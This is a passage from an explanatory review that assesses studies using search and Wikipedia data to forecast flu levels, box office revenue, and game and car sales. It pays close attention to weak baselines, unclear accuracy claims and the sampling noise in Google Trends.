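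Mulc and Steele judged this "on par or better" than the best models that use past flu levels. But they took the figures for those models from Lampos and colleagues, whose study covered flu seasons from 2008 to 2013. Some seasons are much easier to forecast than others, so the comparison can't show which method is better. A simple check would have been to use the previous week's official figure as the forecast for each week of 2022–23. The model was also far less accurate for individual states, where its best version had an error of 24%, and local estimates are the hardest to get quickly from official reporting.

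They applied the same method to American car sales and accounted for 91% of the monthly variation without using any past sales. That is a strong result for search alone, but it doesn't show what search would add to a forecast based on last month's sales, which is what Varian and Choi asked.

Two studies from 2025 compared models with and without search data. *Leveraging Social Media and Google Trends to Identify Waves of Avian Influenza* found that adding Google Trends data significantly improved a model of bird flu outbreaks based on earlier case numbers. The searches must come from people who had noticed an outbreak or read about one, so changes in news coverage could distort the signal.

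The other study is closer to the original dispute. In *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025) forecast American flu hospitalizations one week ahead. Adding raw Google Trends data to their autoregressive model made the forecasts worse. They then grouped related queries, smoothed out random fluctuations using only past data, and removed long-term trends. With the cleaned data, accuracy improved by 58% nationally and by 24% at the state level. These figures are based on squared errors, which exaggerate differences, so the typical error fell by much less than 58%. Their baseline also had no seasonal terms, so some of the improvement may again have come from search data reflecting the time of year.

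The cleaning is necessary because outside researchers don't have the search logs that Google and Yahoo employees could use. Google Trends gives them figures based on a random sample of searches, so the figures change from one day's download to the next. It also reports a zero whenever too few people searched for a term. Djorno and colleagues found that the number of zeros in their data jumped by 40% at the start of 2024, probably because Google had changed its system again. Search data can still help flu forecasters, but they now also have to watch for changes in how Google produces it.

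## Did later studies of consumer demand find the same pattern?

Later studies mostly found the same pattern, at least for games. Searches made before a game's release help predict how well it will sell, but after release, when forecasters can use recent sales, searches add little. Later film studies also found that online interest predicts revenue, but none of those described here tested it against a baseline as strong as the one in the 2010 paper. Music has received very little attention. *Leveraging Online Search Data as a Source of Marketing Insights* (Du and Hsieh, 2023) lists some of the most cited studies that use searches as predictors, and the 2010 paper is the only one on songs.

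### Google's 94%

In *Quantifying Movie Magic with Google Search* (2013), Google claimed it could predict a film's opening-weekend revenue "with 94% accuracy" four weeks before release. It studied 99 of the biggest films of 2012 and used a linear regression with three inputs: the number of searches related to the film's trailer, whether the film belonged to a franchise, and whether it opened in the summer or a major holiday season.

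Google's announcement doesn't define "accuracy", but the term probably means R². Celluloid Junkie, a film industry site, quotes the study's statement that search volume explains "70% of the variation in box office performance", which is how people usually describe R². If so, the 94% doesn't mean that forecasts were typically within 6% of the actual revenue. The 70% would correspond to a correlation of 0.84, almost exactly what the Yahoo team had found for films with searches alone.

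The obvious baseline is franchise status and season, which a studio knows long before anyone searches for a trailer. Google's announcement gives no result for those two alone, so readers can't tell how much the searches added. It also doesn't mention a test on films the model hadn't seen.

Google used another model to make a forecast the day before release, based on searches, clicks on search advertisements, the number of cinemas and franchise status. Its accuracy was 92%, two points lower than that of the forecast made four weeks earlier. Google's explanation was that people who look up a trailer a month ahead strongly intend to see the film. That may be right, but such a small difference between models with different inputs is weak evidence for it. Google also devised its own franchise categories, including one for "midnight" films such as *The Hunger Games*. If its analysts sorted the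 films after seeing how they had opened, hindsight could have improved the fit.

Google sells the advertisements that appear beside searches, so it had a commercial interest in the result, and it announced the study on its advertising blog. There it told film marketers that a film with 20,000 more paid clicks than a similar film could expect to earn up to $7.5 million more on its opening weekend. But people who already want to see a film are more likely to click on its advertisements, so this difference doesn't show that buying more clicks sells more tickets.

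An earlier Google study, with examples from the games publisher Electronic Arts, had the more basic problem of counting some clicks made after a game was already on sale, so its result is only partly a forecast. According to MediaPost's *Game On*, the study found that a game with 250,000 clicks in the ten months around its launch would probably sell between 2 and 4 million copies in its first four months.

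### Other tests on films

Searches for a film seem to reflect more than its advertising, so a studio could learn something from them that it couldn't learn from its own marketing budget. *Using Online Search Data to Forecast New Product Sales* (Kulkarni, 2010), a dissertation that led to a 2012 article with P.K. Kannan and Wendy Moe, examined 63 films. People searched for 61 of them throughout the eight weeks before release, but only seven were advertised for that long. Searches were still linked to opening revenue when the model included advertising. In the studies covered by Du and Hsieh's review, a 1% increase in advertising spending raised searches by only 0.008% to 0.17%.

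Kulkarni's forecasting test is much less informative. The model was fitted to 48 films and tested on 15 others. Its average error was 9.46%, or 3.20% when it included advertising, but these are percentages of the logarithm of revenue. That logarithm averaged about 15, so the first error is about 1.4 on the log scale, or a factor of about four in actual revenue. With advertising, the factor is about 1.6.

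More importantly, the forecasts for those 15 films didn't use data on searches for the films themselves. Search data had only helped define two groups of films, and Kulkarni assigned each of the 15 to a group by its genre, age rating and competition. The second forecast also used each film's advertising spending, which probably explains why that forecast was so much better.

A stronger test used Wikipedia instead of a search engine. Mestyán, Yasseri and Kertész (*Early Prediction of Movie Box Office Success Based on Wikipedia Activity*, 2013) counted the views and edits of the articles on 312 films released in the United States in 2010. They fitted their model to 90% of the films, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested every film. Wikipedia activity alone predicted opening revenue about as well as the number of cinemas did, and combining the two was clearly better.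 About a month before release, the best model had an R² of 0.77.

That month's notice is slightly overstated, because the model used the number of cinemas on the opening weekend, which may not be settled a month ahead. Mestyán and colleagues also predicted revenue in dollars rather than on a logarithmic scale, so the R² depends heavily on the blockbusters. The model did well on *Iron Man 2* and *Toy Story 3* but poorly on small films, predicting negative revenue for some. If online data generally work better for popular films, Google's sample of 99 hits favoured its model.

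The biggest improvement came from China. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Economic Activities of China with Mobile Big Data*, worked at the search company Baidu and counted how often people looked up cinemas on its maps. They estimated the country's total box office each day with this model:

box office(t) = β₀ + β₁ · box office(t − 1) + β₂ · box office(t − 7) + β₃ · map searches(t) + error

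In an out-of-sample test that began in July 2015, adding the map searches to the model cut its average error by 67%, to 13.2 million yuan. An average day's box office was 118 million yuan.

This is an easy kind of nowcasting. The estimate covers all films together and comes only about a day before the official figure, and many people who look up a cinema on a map are probably about to go there. The baseline was also poor. Its average error works out at about 40 million yuan, a third of an average day's takings, and it had no information about public holidays or which films were opening. The result does not show whether map searches can predict the success of a particular new film.

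Dong and colleagues also used the map searches to check reported revenue. The producer of China's top film of 2015 had been accused of inflating the film's revenue with midnight screenings to almost empty cinemas. The gap between reported revenue and the estimate from searches widened sharply from 25 August to 16 September at about 30 cinemas the producer owned, but stayed small at 30 other cinemas.

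### Games after release

Ruohonen and Hyrynsalmi, in *Evaluating the Use of Internet Search Volumes for Time Series Modeling* (2017), followed the weekly sales of 96 video games, for between 21 and 279 weeks each. In its simplest form, their model of sales was:

sales(t) = a + b · sales(t − 1) + c · searches(t − 1) + error

If c is clearly different from zero, last week's searches help predict this week's sales even when last week's sales are known. A matching equation tests whether sales help predict later searches. Searches led sales for 20 of the games, and sales led searches for 13. For 44 games, the two moved together within the same week.

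Chance alone would produce about five apparent leads in each direction, so some of the 20 are probably real. But they weren't much use for forecasting. When Ruohonen and Hyrynsalmi predicted the last four weeks of each series, the models without search data had smaller errors for 59% of the games. They had fitted the models to those same weeks, which usually favours the model with more variables, so the result is stronger evidence against search than it appears. However, they had to fill gaps in the sales data by interpolation, which may have hidden some short leads.

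This doesn't contradict the gain that the Yahoo team found for new games, because the team compared games with each other before they had any sales, while Ruohonen and Hyrynsalmi compared each game with its own past. Suppose game A attracts ten times as many searches as game B before release, and then sells eight times as many copies. The searches correctly predicted which game would sell more. If sales and searches for both games then fall by 20% a week, last week's sales are enough to predict this week's, and adding searches doesn't improve the prediction.

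The 2010 result for songs is harder to reconcile with the later finding. Songs on the chart also have a history, yet searches still improved predictions a lot, though the searches were also more recent than the chart data.

In *Demand forecasting with user-generated online information*, Schaer, Kourentzes and Fildes (2018) tested sales forecasts out of sample for 78 games after release. The hardest benchmark to beat was the naive forecast, which assumes that sales will stay at last week's level. With 20 weeks of data, a model using past sales and searches had errors 19% larger than the naive forecast's when predicting one week ahead. With a year of data, the two were about equal. The best result for search was six weeks ahead with a year of data, where the error was 1.5% smaller than the naive forecast's, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

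However, the forecasts in their breakdown by age start with games that had been out for 28 weeks. In Ruohonen and Hyrynsalmi's data, games made an average of 22% of their recorded sales in the first three weeks. A publisher deciding how many copies to ship for the launch can't learn much from how well search predicts sales half a year later.

### Games before release

The same three researchers, Schaer, Kourentzes and Fildes, got a much better result when they looked at the period before release. In *Predictive competitive intelligence with prerelease online search traffic*, they took the position of a publisher forecasting sales of a competitor's game, where search should help most. Adding search data improved accuracy by more than 18% over models that used the publisher's own sales records and the games' characteristics.

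Drexel University's *How a New Model Effectively Predicts New Product Sales Prior to Launch* (2026) describes how companies could use pre-release forecasts of a product's lifetime sales. With enough notice, a company can order from a cheaper, slower manufacturer, or move a launch away from a competitor's. In the latest experiment on games, searches were informative up to 18 weeks before release and improved forecasts of lifetime sales by 21% in the best case.

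*Prerelease Buzz Evolution Patterns and New Product Performance* (Xiong and Bharadwaj, 2014) found that tracking how online discussion of games grew before release improved on forecasts from product characteristics and advertising. Du and Hsieh list the study as using Google Trends, with improvements of 28% to 36%, but according to University of Georgia's *Using online buzz to forecast new product sales*, it examined blog and forum posts about more than 650 games. The result is still relevant because posts and searches both reflect public interest, though far fewer people write posts than search.

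### How good were the baselines?

Schaer and colleagues also reviewed 61 studies that used searches, social media or reviews to forecast outcomes such as unemployment and fashion sales. Of these, 95% reported that the online data helped, but Schaer and colleagues considered the benchmarks adequate in only 18%. Most studies tested their models on held-out data. The usual weakness was that they compared a model with the online data to the same model without it, and never checked whether a standard method would beat both.

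They showed why this matters by repeating Varian and Choi's forecasts of American vehicle and parts sales with some standard methods added. One was Holt-Winters, which keeps updating its estimates of the level, trend and seasonal pattern of sales. These are the average errors:

| Period | Past sales | Past sales and searches | Same as last month | Holt-Winters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2005 to July 2011 | 6.34% | 5.67% | 6.88% | 4.37% |
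| Recession, 2007–09 | 8.87% | 6.97% | 5.87% | 4.84% |

Holt-Winters, which doesn't use searches, was more accurate than both of the original models. During the recession, when search had seemed most valuable, even repeating last month's figure was more accurate. But the differences between the methods weren't statistically significant, and Schaer and colleagues didn't try adding searches to Holt-Winters, so search may still improve forecasts.

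Their 2016 slides, *Forecasting demand with internet searches and (social media shares)*, also criticise the Yahoo study, giving it as an example of a study without out-of-sample evaluation. The study did include out-of-sample evaluation in the ordinary sense of the term, though its film and game tests didn't follow the order of release.

Du and Hsieh are more optimistic. They put the out-of-sample improvements in the literature at between 4% and 81%. Both figures seem to come from the 2010 paper and to be increases in correlation, 4% for sequels and 81% for new games. Most forecasting studies report reductions in error instead. If the forecasts have the right average and spread, the same results are error reductions of about 7% for sequels and 33% for new games.

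The retail studies in their review mostly concern cars, and the gains are smaller. Hu and colleagues (2014) added searches to a model of how advertising affects car sales, which improved forecasts of those sales by 4.5% to 15.7%. Du and colleagues (2015) already had marketing data and searches for each car in their model, and gained another 10.5% by adding searches for features such as fuel efficiency. Those searches can show a change in what buyers want before it is obvious which cars will benefit.

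### From Yahoo's logs to Google Trends

Most later researchers haven't had search logs like Yahoo's and have used Google Trends instead. From its sample of searches, it works out what share contain the chosen words in each period, and rescales the shares so that the largest is 100:

index(t) = 100 × share(t) / largest share in the series

Ruohonen and Hyrynsalmi looked up each game separately, so a game that peaked at 5 million searches and one that peaked at 50,000 would both have a maximum of 100. Their data therefore couldn't have shown whether games with more searches sold more copies, which is the question Goel et al. studied in 2010.

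Researchers can recover relative sizes because Google Trends puts up to five terms on the same scale. They can include one game in every batch and use it to link the batches. Putting the Yahoo team's 106 games on a single scale would take at least 27 batches. Choosing the linking game is difficult because an obscure game can score close to zero when compared with a very popular one.

Long daily series need similar repairs, because Google Trends gives daily figures only for periods of about eight months or less. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026) uses daily data from September 2019 to December 2024. The researchers built each series by joining downloads that overlapped by 45 days, using the overlaps to put them on the same scale.

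Sampling makes results harder to replicate. Schaer and colleagues describe one study that downloaded the same data repeatedly over 50 days and found a standard deviation of more than 15%. Another found that downloads from different days always had a correlation of at least 0.99, so the problem is much worse for some searches than for others. It can also affect conclusions. Li repeated one of Varian and Choi's experiments with newly downloaded data and got different forecasts. Averaging many downloads helps, but nobody knows how many are enough.

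Google provides search counts through Keyword Planner, a tool for advertisers. But the counts are monthly, go back only four years and arrive two to three weeks late, so they are of little use in the last weeks before a release. Outsiders also can't use the Yahoo team's method of checking whether a search led to a page about the right film or game. Ruohonen and Hyrynsalmi had to match titles by their words alone, and dropped games called *Cars*, *Skate* and *Gun* because too many of the searches were about something else.
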